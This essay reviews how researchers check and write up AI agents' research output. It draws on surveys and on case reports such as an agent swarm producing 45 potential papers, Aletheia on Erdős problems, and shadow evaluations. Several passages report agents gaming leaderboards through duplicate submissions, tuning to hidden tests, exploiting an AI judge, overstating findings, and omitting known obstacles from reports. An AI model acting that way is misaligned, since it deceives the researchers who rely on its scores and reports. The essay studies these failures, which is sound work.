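Counting tasks that people would not otherwise have done makes the time saved look larger than it is, and so makes checking look like a smaller share of it. If a researcher would never have built a dashboard by hand, having an agent build it saves her no time, but she still spends an hour making sure that it shows the right numbers.

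METR found other signs that the answers were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for the tendency to overestimate, overcorrected for it, or had different work to do. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

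Respondents also estimated their gain in March 2025 at about 1.3 times, although METR's trial was finding a slowdown around then. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. It also used a convenience sample. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, while the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts.

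### What people do when they check

What people do when they check is a better guide to whether they find the errors than the hours they spend, however accurately those hours are recorded. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts that researchers who write code gave in the summer of 2025. Each person described one recent task for which they had used AI and how they had decided the result was acceptable.

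In 52.8 percent of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. The next most common checks were inspecting the output, reading the code and looking at plots. Only 3 percent mentioned automated tests, and 2 percent mentioned review by another person. These shares are minimums because O'Brien and colleagues recorded only what people explicitly reported. Someone who wrote that they had looked at a plot was not counted as having run the code, although they must have run it. The word "test" was counted as an automated test only when the account clearly meant one. Even with some undercounting, most of this checking seems to have been done by one person looking at one result.

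A researcher who runs the code will soon notice a crash or an absurd number. Running it helps much less when the result is wrong but plausible, as in the voting study, and researchers often write code because they don't yet know the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also cite a study in which Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check analyses made by AI. The analysts first asked what the tool had done, and when something looked wrong, they checked whether the results made sense. If people usually work this way, they may never look at the data when an error leaves the output looking normal.

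Researchers checked the AI's work in similar ways regardless of their programming experience, but their confidence differed. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI to do the task more than they trusted themselves, while experienced programmers trusted themselves more. Researchers' confidence in their own checking was not reliably related to the methods they reported. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could do the task alone.

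Some of this may be reasonable, since a person who could do the task alone is probably better at judging the result, and a tool can deserve trust. But a researcher's confidence in having checked something is weak evidence of how they checked it.

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and their colleagues (2026) asked 15 researchers, eleven of them doctoral students, to say what they were thinking while they used AI tools for the early stages of research. The sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Participants explored a topic from one starting paper with a language-model tool of their choice, then picked out promising lines of research with Research Rabbit, which searches citation networks. Finally, they used Elicit, which summarises papers and answers questions about them, and had to judge the summaries and outlines it produced.

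The tools' confident tone made it harder for participants to tell which statements needed the most scrutiny. If every sentence sounds equally certain, a reader has to check more of the text or guess where to look. Participants also had trouble working out where information came from, because they couldn't see how the tools had found their sources or built their answers. Their trust depended on the task and was easily lost. They developed workarounds to regain control of their judgements. Gautam and Choi conclude that AI often added to the mental effort of research instead of reducing it.

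A task can take more effort and still take less time. The study did not measure the net effect on time, and its design probably encouraged careful checking, because participants knew that researchers were watching and one of their tasks was to evaluate the AI's output. Many had also learned to do research before these tools became common, so they could compare an AI summary with how they would have read the papers themselves. Someone trained with the tools from the start may not be able to make that comparison.

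None of these studies compares the checks with a known set of errors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also found little data on how often errors that AI introduces into AI companies' own research escape human review. They propose that companies track how researchers divide their time, possibly with software. They also propose that companies look back at how well their oversight has worked, which they rate as the most laborious of their proposals for tracking oversight. In its survey, METR also asked respondents how they review what their AI tools do, but it did not have the capacity to analyse the answers.

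## Case reports of reviewing what agents produced

Case reports describe particular projects, including how much the agents produced and how much of it a person has read, whereas surveys record how people say they check an agent's work.

### Forty-five potential papers for 800 dollars a month

In early 2026 Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University expected to work closely with agents. They built several generations of tools in which they directed the research, pointed the agents to the literature and checked each result before the work moved on. None of these tools got far enough for them to judge it. For the experiment in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* they removed themselves from the process, and the agents had results within a day.

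The research scopes ranged from quantum interior-point methods for sparse problems to all of mixed-integer nonlinear programming, a field of optimisation. The two researchers gave the agents software, full access to the computer, and papers that the agents had usually collected themselves. They told the agents to make substantial, original and correct contributions and not to stop, even after reaching a publishable result. The agents also had to get every result reviewed by another agent with no memory of the work, correct any problems and keep negative results. In later prompts, the researchers asked for papers, or for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They decided when to ask for papers and proofs and made general requests about relevance and presentation, but they supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no results.

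Most runs used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Two Claude and two ChatGPT subscriptions cost $200 each per month, or $800 in total. At metered prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000, according to a rough estimate from the session logs. Thousands of agents took part, all on one machine, and agents running one company's model checked work done with the other's.

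By 25 September the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science. They had completed drafts of 22, covered nine more in a single summary document and left the other 14 as notes. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments in a sixth area, catalysis, but no one has run any of them. The drafts and summary documents fill 1,699 pages, not counting the notes. Most of the claimed advances are small steps beyond published work, though a few, if correct, would settle published conjectures. In one run, the agents wrote more notes on the first day than the researchers could read in a week.

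### An assumption of three days per paper

Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take months. They count each potential paper and each catalysis programme as one item and assume that an item takes three working days:

53 items × 3 days = 159 days

That is about 160 working days, or more than seven months of full-time work for one person. The figure of three days per item is an assumption, and the researchers write that they don't yet know how long an item takes on average. The total is proportional to that figure, so the review would take about eleven weeks at one day per item and more than two years at ten.

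They think three days is more likely to be too short than too long. The reviewer would have to read about eleven of the 1,699 pages a day as well as the notes, judge whether each result is correct, new and useful, and make sure any errors are corrected. About nine-tenths of those pages are on optimisation, their own field. The rest are in their colleagues' fields, where they would probably need longer. Some of the 14 papers that exist only as notes may take less time because there is less to read, or more because nobody has explained the argument.

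The estimate implies a low value of r, the ratio of checking time to the time the work would take by hand. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that people in these fields usually publish only a few papers a year and share the authorship of most of them. If one person wrote three a year alone, each would take about 77 working days, and a three-day review would put r at about 0.04. Even a ten-day review would put it at only 0.13. These figures are rough, since researchers also teach and share the work with coauthors. They suggest that the backlog builds up because agents need almost no human time to produce the next paper, so reviewers fall behind even when they check quickly.

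A researcher who approved one good paper every three days would still be extraordinarily productive. Reaching that rate depends on how many of the 45 papers are good, which a reviewer can learn only by reviewing them.

### Errors that the agents found first

Agents found and corrected every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in the output, including some major ones, before any person looked at the work.

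One of these errors concerned lower bounds, which are values that no solution to a minimisation problem can go below. The agents built a pipeline that computed these bounds and wrote a certificate for each one, a file of evidence that a separate program can check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. In a later audit, an agent found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The program did not enforce certain mathematical conditions, and some inferences that should have been exact were off by up to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

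The agents repaired the pipeline, withdrew the claim and kept the old records. On rechecking, 188 of the 269 bounds passed, and the other 81 (30 percent) were left without justification. A new run certified 203 bounds, the figure in the final draft. Nobody has shown any of the rejected bounds to be false. A reviewer had to examine the checker itself to find the fault, because all 269 certificates would have passed if someone had rerun the original checker.

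This is good evidence that agents can find subtle errors in agents' work, but little evidence about whether they find more than people would. The prompts required agents to review every result immediately, while the researchers read the output later and have read only part of it, so the agents had the first chance at every error. Because Gusev and Bernal Neira did not review the same material independently, they can't say which errors they would have caught, and nobody knows how many errors both they and the agents would miss.

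They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. They have not yet confirmed for themselves that the statements proved in Lean match the claims in the drafts. They have released the output unedited so others can examine it, and propose to measure how reliable agent review is by having experts check random samples.

### Papers that people read and papers that only agents read

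*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a much better-funded project that also left most of its papers to AI reviewers. The Google system takes a problem from a recent machine-learning paper and tries to improve on the published method. It tests ideas on part of a benchmark before running them in full, removes components to see which ones matter, and writes a paper. One agent then reviews the draft, and another runs further experiments to answer the criticism. With Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, the system improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems. On a subset of 33, a paper took an average of 2.5 days and cost an average of $3,765 for model use and virtual machines.

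Two AI reviewers scored all 86 papers. ScholarPeer, whose reviews the system also uses to revise its drafts, accepted 91.9 percent. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the revisions, accepted 72.1 percent. The effect of repeated revision shows why the second score is more informative. For 49 of the papers, acceptance rates changed as follows:

| Rounds of review and revision | ScholarPeer | Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
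| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| One | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| Two | 93.9% | 69.4% |

The first round raised the scores from both reviewers. The second raised only the score from the reviewer whose comments the system was answering. The other reviewer's score fell by only two papers out of 49, but it gives no sign that the second round improved the papers.

Nine experienced human reviewers read 33 of the 86 papers and rated them 3.7 out of 5 on average for overall maturity and readiness for a leading conference. In direct comparisons with accepted human papers, the average was 3.0, which means parity on that scale. The reviewers slightly preferred the human papers for the soundness of their methods and the system's papers for their choice of baselines and benchmarks.

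The 33 were all the papers that the system had produced from problems in NeurIPS 2025 papers, so nobody had picked out the best ones, but they were not a random sample of the 86. Most of the others came from problems in "spotlight" papers at the ICML 2026 conference, which were stronger competition. The Stanford reviewer gave the system's NeurIPS papers an average of 5.6 and the human originals 5.5. For the spotlights, the system's papers averaged 5.7 and the originals 6.1. People therefore compared papers from the group in which the system was more likely to match the originals.

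Someone who reads only the PDF also cannot check whether the method section matches the code. Nam and colleagues tested versions of the system without the agent that makes this comparison. The method section did not match the code in 11 of 49 papers, even though every reported score was reproducible. With the agent, all 49 matched. The system's builders ran this audit themselves.

In *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark of earlier research systems, human experts read only the ten papers that an automated review had accepted. Each paper received three human reviews. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they were markedly more critical than the automated review. Filtering first saves human time and still lets people catch papers that the filter should have rejected, but good papers that it wrongly rejected go unnoticed because nobody reads them.

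### Sixty-three correct answers, thirteen of them useful

The screening of the Erdős problems shows more clearly what people have to read to find a few good results. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website that marks each as open or solved. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the answers.

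The team did not have enough experts to read 700 answers, so an AI verifier inside Aletheia selected 212 that might be correct. Human mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, then reviewed these quickly, accepting less reliable judgements to narrow the set to 27. Specialists examined those in detail and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a result was new.

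Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid solutions to a misread or badly stated problem, often a trivial one. Eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, and the other five seemed new. The team's experts thought none of the five would merit a research paper on its own.

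The longest and hardest step was the last one, establishing whether a solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem. A formal proof would not have helped with either check. The count of new solutions was once nine and fell as the search went on. One problem had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question Erdős had asked. Aletheia solved another, non-trivial problem exactly as the website stated it. The website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts found that Erdős had misstated his own question.

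Feng and colleagues point out that claims about AI accelerating science tend to count the successes and leave out the time people spend on wrong answers. Their own figures show how much that matters. If grading a candidate takes t hours on average and a share y of the candidates is useful, then each useful result costs

t / y hours of grading.

With 13 useful answers out of 200, y is 6.5 percent, so each useful answer takes about 15 times as much grading as a single candidate. For each of the five apparently new answers the factor is 40, which would turn a one-hour check into a working week. The r for a single successful paper is therefore misleading when the agent also produced many failures. For the swarm experiment y is missing, because nobody knows what share of the 45 potential papers will survive.

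The 13 successes out of 700 problems also can't be read as a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects that the 13 mix new solutions with solutions found in the literature, and that the 700 problems were only labelled open on a website, not confirmed to be open. People never graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's verifier had set aside, so some of them may be correct. The figures describe an agent from December 2025. A newer one would presumably produce fewer flawed answers, but a better prover would not by itself remove the ambiguous questions or the forgotten papers.

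When a computer checks the proofs, people can sometimes review everything. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, describes an earlier project in which people reviewed all 44 conjectures that a system had resolved. They looked for errors in the translation from ordinary mathematics into code and found none. That is a much smaller job than grading 200 written arguments. The benchmark's developers think some conjectures in their larger collection probably contain such errors.

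### Eighty hours over ten days

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) breaks down the researcher's hours, which reports on the projects above do not. One person carried out the project at Drexel University in February 2026 to find out whether language models can write mathematics questions as good as those in the SAT, the American college entrance test. AI tools extracted 1,071 real questions from PDF files and matched them with passages from open textbooks. Two small models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote new questions and scored both the old and the new ones on 24 criteria.

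The work took about 80 hours:

| Activity | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Framing the research and defining the problem | 8 |
| Acquiring and formatting data | 10 |
| Building and running the pipeline | 42 |
| Designing the evaluation and analysing the results | 12 |
| Quality control and interpretation | 8 |

On these figures, checking and interpreting took a tenth of the researcher's time. Checking probably took more than that, because the 42 hours on the pipeline included testing scripts and recovering from failures. The hours are also approximate, since An worked about eight hours a day for ten days and kept a coarse log of activities, which is more reliable than a guess made months later but less precise than a timed record.

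The comparison with work by hand is even weaker. An estimates that a doctoral student would have needed about six months, but acknowledges that the estimate is retrospective. At 40 hours a week, six months is about 1,040 hours, so the project would have been 13 times as fast with AI. The eight hours of quality control would then give an r of less than 0.01.

Such a low r mostly shows how little a person checked. The two models wrote more than 2,100 questions, and eight hours spread evenly over them comes to less than 14 seconds each. An spot-checked the output and left the scoring to the models, which on average rated their own questions slightly above real SAT questions that experts had vetted. An thinks the more likely reason is that the new questions matched the style the models rate highly, though they could also have been better. Ratings from human experts could help settle this, but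 they remain future work. The six months of manual work would have included people reviewing the questions, so the two figures don't describe work of the same quality.

A measured value of r is therefore hard to interpret without some evidence of how many errors the checking found or missed.

### Five runs with nothing left out

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) removed people from an earlier stage, the choice of question. The instructions pointed the agents towards societal problems that they could study with open data. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the question, did the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. GPT-6 Astra criticised Sol's five best candidate questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the first draft together with the code and records. In five runs in October 2026, the agents took between 6.5 and 11.7 hours to finish a draft. During the runs, people only entered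 an access key and opened a terminal.

The reviewing agent took 20 to 73 minutes per paper, about 7 percent of the time the research agent had worked. It reran every study and reproduced the reported numbers. It also raised 40 points, and the research agent accepted all of them at least in part. The main ones concerned interpretation. One study tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar water conditions. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported improvement, but scrambled summaries produced improvements just as large. The research agent had written a rule in advance for this situation and then ignored it in the paper's abstract. After the review, it described the main result as not established.

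A person who checked only that the code ran and gave the right numbers would have accepted the original claim. In this case an agent caught the problem, with the help of a plan that the research agent had recorded before it saw the results. No person has evaluated the papers yet. Models from two other families reviewed only the finished papers and mostly rated them around workshop level, below the main track of a leading conference. They gave low marks for generality and clarity.

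The runs are most useful for how Fujimura reported them. The preregistered plan required reporting every run, whatever its result. Fujimura discloses two deviations. First, Fujimura counted a pilot run after seeing three later results, and dropped the last planned run. Second, Fujimura chose the reviews of the PDF versions as the main outside evaluation after seeing reviews of the same papers in another format. The system had gone through thirteen development runs before these five, but nobody selected the five papers from a larger set.

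The time figures from all these projects come from different kinds of record:

| Project | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* | About 160 working days to review everything | Assumed three days per item |
| An | About 8 of 80 hours on quality control and interpretation | Approximate hours and a coarse activity log |
| An | Six months for the same project by hand | Estimated afterwards |
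| Nam and colleagues | 2.5 days to produce a paper | Measured running time of the system |
| Fujimura | 20 to 73 minutes to review a draft | Run records, for an agent reviewer |

The most precise figures are for machines, while those for human time are an assumption, a coarse record and a guess about work that nobody did.

The authors also chose which projects to write about, which could bias the reports toward successes. Some guarded against this. Feng and colleagues published their failures along with their successes, and Gusev and Bernal Neira released everything. But a team whose agents produce nothing usable, or whose members give up on checking the output, has less reason to write a paper. The tools that Gusev and Bernal Neira abandoned are on record only because their next attempt worked. All the projects also dealt with theory, code or public data, which suit agents. Readers can learn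 from these reports what kinds of error occur and which checks catch them, but not how long review takes in a typical project.

### A successful run on closer inspection

A knowledgeable person can also misjudge a run as a whole, as a case from AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, shows. In each run, a research team gave a task to a group of four to six Claude agents, which typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. A program scored every submission on data kept separate from the agents' own tests and posted the score on a leaderboard. In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented associations without making it less coherent. The researcher in charge knew the task well and reported that the run had gone well. The agents had stayed focused, and the best score had climbed steadily.

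The team then looked at the agents' conduct. At intervals during the run, it had copied each agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without competition. Another model scored how closely the answers and the agent's behaviour matched what the researcher wanted. Where the score dropped, the team found that one agent had stopped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public test and tuned its work directly to the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping for a lucky result.

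Repeated entries can raise a score without any improvement in the work. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of ten equally good entries will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. A rising line on the leaderboard therefore reflects luck as well as progress, and the researcher had relied partly on that line. The team concluded that the cheating had not spoiled the run overall, so the first verdict was more incomplete than wrong.

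The researcher also made the opposite mistake. In a rerun of another task, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, and most of them repeatedly resubmitted the same text to exploit an inconsistent AI judge. The researcher dismissed the entire run, but the same questioning revealed stretches of real work, including an agent that had restarted with a clean memory and begun collecting new data.

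The method has weaknesses, since an agent can give a false account of its goals and a model scores the answers. The team presented its cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such misjudgements are. Reading the submissions instead was also difficult, because the agents' descriptions became harder to understand as the runs went on. The team suspects that a researcher who already has an opinion of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find. If so, more hours of review would mainly make the researcher more confident in that opinion.

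## Case reports of writing up and presenting agents' work

Besides reporting correct results, a paper has to explain why the question matters, pick out the main finding, relate it to earlier work and state each claim as strongly as the evidence allows. A researcher who runs a project makes most of these decisions while doing the work, but someone who starts from an agent's output has to make them afterwards, often without the information needed.

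Files of results seldom record why a question was asked, because that reason comes before any data. The main finding may have changed several times during the work. An agent can list related papers in minutes, but the author can't say what is new without knowing exactly which method produced the results. How strongly the author should state a claim depends partly on attempts that the draft may not mention. This matters most for negative results, because "we found no method that works" means little unless the reader knows how hard anyone looked.

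### A draft that read like a list of experiments

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have language models turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments, judged the results and outlined the paper. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three attempts failed before the writing stage. The fourth tested whether a method for detecting hallucinations could also detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). It found serious limits. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper.

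The early drafts were technically accurate but mechanical. When outlining the paper, the agent relied on the most recent files and didn't go back to the first versions of the idea and hypotheses. The drafts read like a list of experiments with no motivation, although the motivation was in the project folder. Trehan and Chopra then had the agents log each session and told the writing agent to draw on those logs as well as the results.

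The agents also overstated their findings. Claude Code would describe the work as "the first ever paper" in its area, regardless of the experimental results. Trehan and Chopra attribute some of this optimism to the agents judging experiments from summary reports instead of the raw logs. An author who joins at the end and reads only the summaries would start with the same inflated view of the results.

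People and Claude Code edited the paper in two rounds, first to make it flow and then to tone down the claims. People also removed bar charts that followed naturally from the results but weren't central to the paper's story, a decision that required knowing what the story was.

Trehan and Chopra reported in the conference's checklist that AI did at least 95 percent of the writing, and they described the human part as a sanity check and minor copy-editing. Elsewhere they wrote that human intervention remained necessary during writing. Both statements can be true, because changing a few words can turn an inflated claim into a defensible one. The share of the text a person wrote is therefore a poor measure of how much the paper depended on that person.

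### Two papers graded by people who had studied the same question

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave newer models a harder test, which they call a shadow evaluation (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, had an agent work on it without seeing the human team's findings, and asked members of that team to review the agent's results.

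The first question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The seven-member human team included David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute. The second question concerned TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the model less accurate. The alarm had to work without the right answers for the new data. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and three colleagues had worked on that problem.

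Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra computing credit and full web access. They searched the literature, fixed broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to repair a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite of the first versions, which were inscrutable.

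Africa and Nguyen graded the papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and rejected both:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Some objections were to the research itself, such as small datasets with little justification, but many others were to decisions made in writing it up.

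Africa couldn't tell what practical or scientific problem the personas paper solved. The paper's main result was that changing a model's weights worked no better than changing its internal activations when the two methods had the same capacity. Africa added in a side comment that the agent had missed the point of the human team's paper, which was to create a space of traits that people could use when training future personas. The agent's instructions covered why personas matter for safety, but the agent didn't use this to justify doing this particular study.

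The papers also didn't make clear what was important. Nguyen complained that the TabPFN paper read so uniformly that the main points were impossible to pick out quickly, and that engineering details obscured the method. The personas agent dropped its planned headline finding after an early test, and a later comparison overturned the claim that replaced it. Losing two main claims may well have turned the draft into a collection of measurements.

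The TabPFN paper described its alarm in two conflicting ways. One section described a statistical test from a paper by Pouget and colleagues, while an appendix described a simple threshold on the model's change in confidence. Nguyen pointed out that the first method was a fraction of what Pouget and colleagues had done and that Guillory and colleagues had already published exactly the second, so neither would have been new. The agents also cited fewer references than the human teams, with 36 against 69 for TabPFN and 16 against 52 for personas.

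The TabPFN paper's boldest claim was far too strong. The agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no alarm based on the model's internal signals could beat one that ignored them. Nguyen called this "proof by example". Nguyen agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the agent probably had the right results but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Africa found the personas paper, by contrast, "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point that it was unclear what the agent had done.

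Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. According to Africa, the main text of the personas paper had only one figure, a diagram. The human team's paper had 15 figures.

### Why the prose was so hedged

The agents had received most of these criticisms before they finished. Each could send its paper to a reviewing agent that saw only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form. In the final review of the TabPFN paper, the reviewing agent pointed out that negative results for six hand-designed statistics didn't establish the general claim. For the personas paper, the reviewing agent objected to the hand-picked traits and to 40 lines of hedging and arguing with imaginary reviewers.

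The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. After each round of criticism, the research agents narrowed their claims and added caveats without rethinking the data or the methods, which probably explains much of the hedging. The reviews also listed serious and trivial objections together, and the research agents gave them similar weight. An author who knows the project has to decide which objections defeat the main claim and which need only a brief mention, and this is harder when the list is longer.

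The agents also misjudged which reviewer to trust. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. It was also the more lenient of two AI reviewers that scored Google's ScientistTwo papers after revision.

The team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by using a real dataset that had shifted from its training data, but again its experiments were too small and it reported a negative result. It spent almost all of the $3,000 in just over two days, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. The draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

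Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which could have made them hard on a different approach. This bias would most affect their judgements of significance, whereas any careful reader could have found the contradictory methods. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results.

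Finding out what had happened took much longer than reading the papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the researchers, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs for causes of failure. Because the team had that purpose, the figure doesn't show how long an author would need, but an author would want some of the same information, such as which ideas the agent dropped and on what evidence.

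Newer models may write better. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the new Astra's writing as more direct, with less filler. But thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. If both tendencies carry over to research papers, drafts will be easier to read, but an author who joins late will see fewer signs of trouble in them.

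OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than AI at choosing research directions and judging scientific text, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on a company study. One doubted that their advantage in choosing ideas would last.

### Supervisors who decided what to report

In a stellar spectroscopy project, people who knew the subject made the kinds of decisions that had gone wrong in the shadow evaluations. In *AI Agents as a Research Team*, Gebran and Bentley (2026) supervised an orchestrating agent and eight specialist agents running on xAI's Grok. The agents built a neural network that predicts a star's spectrum from nine properties, including its temperature and the abundances of five elements. Gebran and Bentley had published two similar models and supplied the notebooks and a database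 of 216,651 computed spectra.

One decision was which figure to report as the network's main error. A first evaluation gave about 0.024, but the agents discovered that it had scaled the data differently from the training run. With the scaling matched, the error was 0.003681, and Gebran and Bentley approved that figure for the paper. They don't attribute the whole difference to the scaling, because the two evaluations also used different numerical precision.

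As the agents raised the magnesium abundance of a simulated cool star, the absorption lines predicted by the network deepened and then became shallower again. One agent objected to presenting a plot of this as evidence that the network followed the physics. The database held only one matching reference spectrum, so nobody could tell whether the reversal was an error. Gebran and Bentley kept the plot and explained which comparison would show whether it was.

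The agents also tried four other network designs on 256 test spectra. The best had an error of 0.0096, against 0.0037 for the original. Gebran and Bentley couldn't show that the designs had received equal training, so they reported the comparison as exploratory rather than as evidence that the original design is better.

The agents in the shadow evaluations received similar objections but had nobody to decide what the objections implied. The comparison is loose because the fields and models differ, and because Gebran and Bentley chose which episodes to describe. They estimate that the analysis and first draft took less than a week, but they didn't measure their working time. The estimate also excludes the years of earlier work that made them good judges of the results.

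They supervised the project but don't have a complete record of it. Their account of the workflow relies on a summary that the orchestrating agent wrote afterwards, and they lack details such as the full training budgets of the rejected designs. Authors who take part throughout a project may know enough to limit a claim but still be unable to document how the agents reached it.

### Writing as a way of checking

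One argument for having people write the paper is that writing is a way to check the work. An author has to settle on one account of each step in the method and explain why the evidence supports each conclusion. An author who gets stuck has found a gap, either in the work or in their own understanding of it.

The TabPFN paper shows what can happen without this check. The agent described one method in the section and another in the appendix, and left the contradiction in place. A person who tried to explain the alarm would probably have noticed this and had to find out which method the code used. Nguyen noticed it only when trying to work out which method had produced one of the tables.

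Agents can do part of this checking. Schwartz's agent found mismatched formulas when he made it compare its draft with its notes, and ScientistTwo had an agent that compared the method section with the code. Such comparisons can make a paper consistent, but they don't show its human authors whether they could explain it. Editing an agent's draft can reveal gaps if the editor goes back to the raw results, as Trehan and Chopra recommend for evaluating experiments, but an editor who only improves the sentences may miss them. None of these projects compared how many errors people find by writing, editing and reading, so the size of the benefit from writing is unknown.

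*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, by contrast, argues that a result can be correct without a motivation, a survey of related work or polished prose, and that much of this text exists to persuade human reviewers. The researchers roughly estimate that writing the papers took more tokens than obtaining the results. They accept that people need explanations to use results and steer later work, but they would write these separately, for a particular reader when somebody needs one, possibly generating them on request.

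This is convincing for text such as "the first ever paper", which nobody would miss, but less so for motivation and related work. Africa's question about what the personas study was for and Nguyen's finding that the TabPFN method already existed were among the strongest reasons to reject the papers. An author who had tried to write those passages honestly might have noticed the same problems before submitting.

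### Publishing claims one at a time

Gusev and Bernal Neira propose making the single claim the basic unit of publication. A short record would give the claim, its assumptions, how it was checked, the search for earlier work and what the result is for, with a link to the proof or to code that others can rerun. The record would also show whether a computer had checked the claim, agents had reviewed it, experts had audited a sample of similar claims, or a person had reviewed it. They argue that claims, unlike a fifty-page paper, can be checked by machine or sampled. They also argue that results no person has read currently have no accepted place to appear.

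A record for the TabPFN study might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Six statistics based on the model's internals did not beat methods that ignore them |
| Assumptions | Mostly artificial shifts in the data |
| Checks | Code available to rerun; reviewed by agents and by one expert |
| Earlier work | Methods by Guillory and colleagues and by Pouget and colleagues |
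| Use | Shows other researchers which signals look unpromising |

In this form, the claim that no such alarm is possible would have had no evidence to link to. A link to the code would also have shown which of the two methods the agent had used. Records would also be easier to correct. In the swarm experiment, the status of each of the 81 bounds that failed the recheck could have been changed without affecting the others.

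A reader of separate records would lose the connections between claims. The personas agent reported results for five traits, but Africa noted that they didn't hold when the agent tested ten. Someone who found only the five-trait record could mistake an accurate claim for a general one. A collection of records also doesn't show which claim matters most, and Trehan and Chopra's early draft had the same weakness.

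Explanations generated on request could restore some of this, but only if the agents recorded their reasons as they worked. Otherwise the model would have to come up with plausible reasons afterwards. Someone would also have to check each explanation, and readers who received different versions would have no common text to criticise.

How much this matters depends on the result. A program can use a formally proved bound without an accompanying explanation, but a person deciding whether to build on the personas study needs to know why the agent chose those traits and what happened with the others. Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that papers may survive in a shorter form. A short paper could leave the details to the records and focus on how the claims fit together, but someone would still have to understand the work well enough to write it.

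## Audits of agent-written papers and tests of ways to check them

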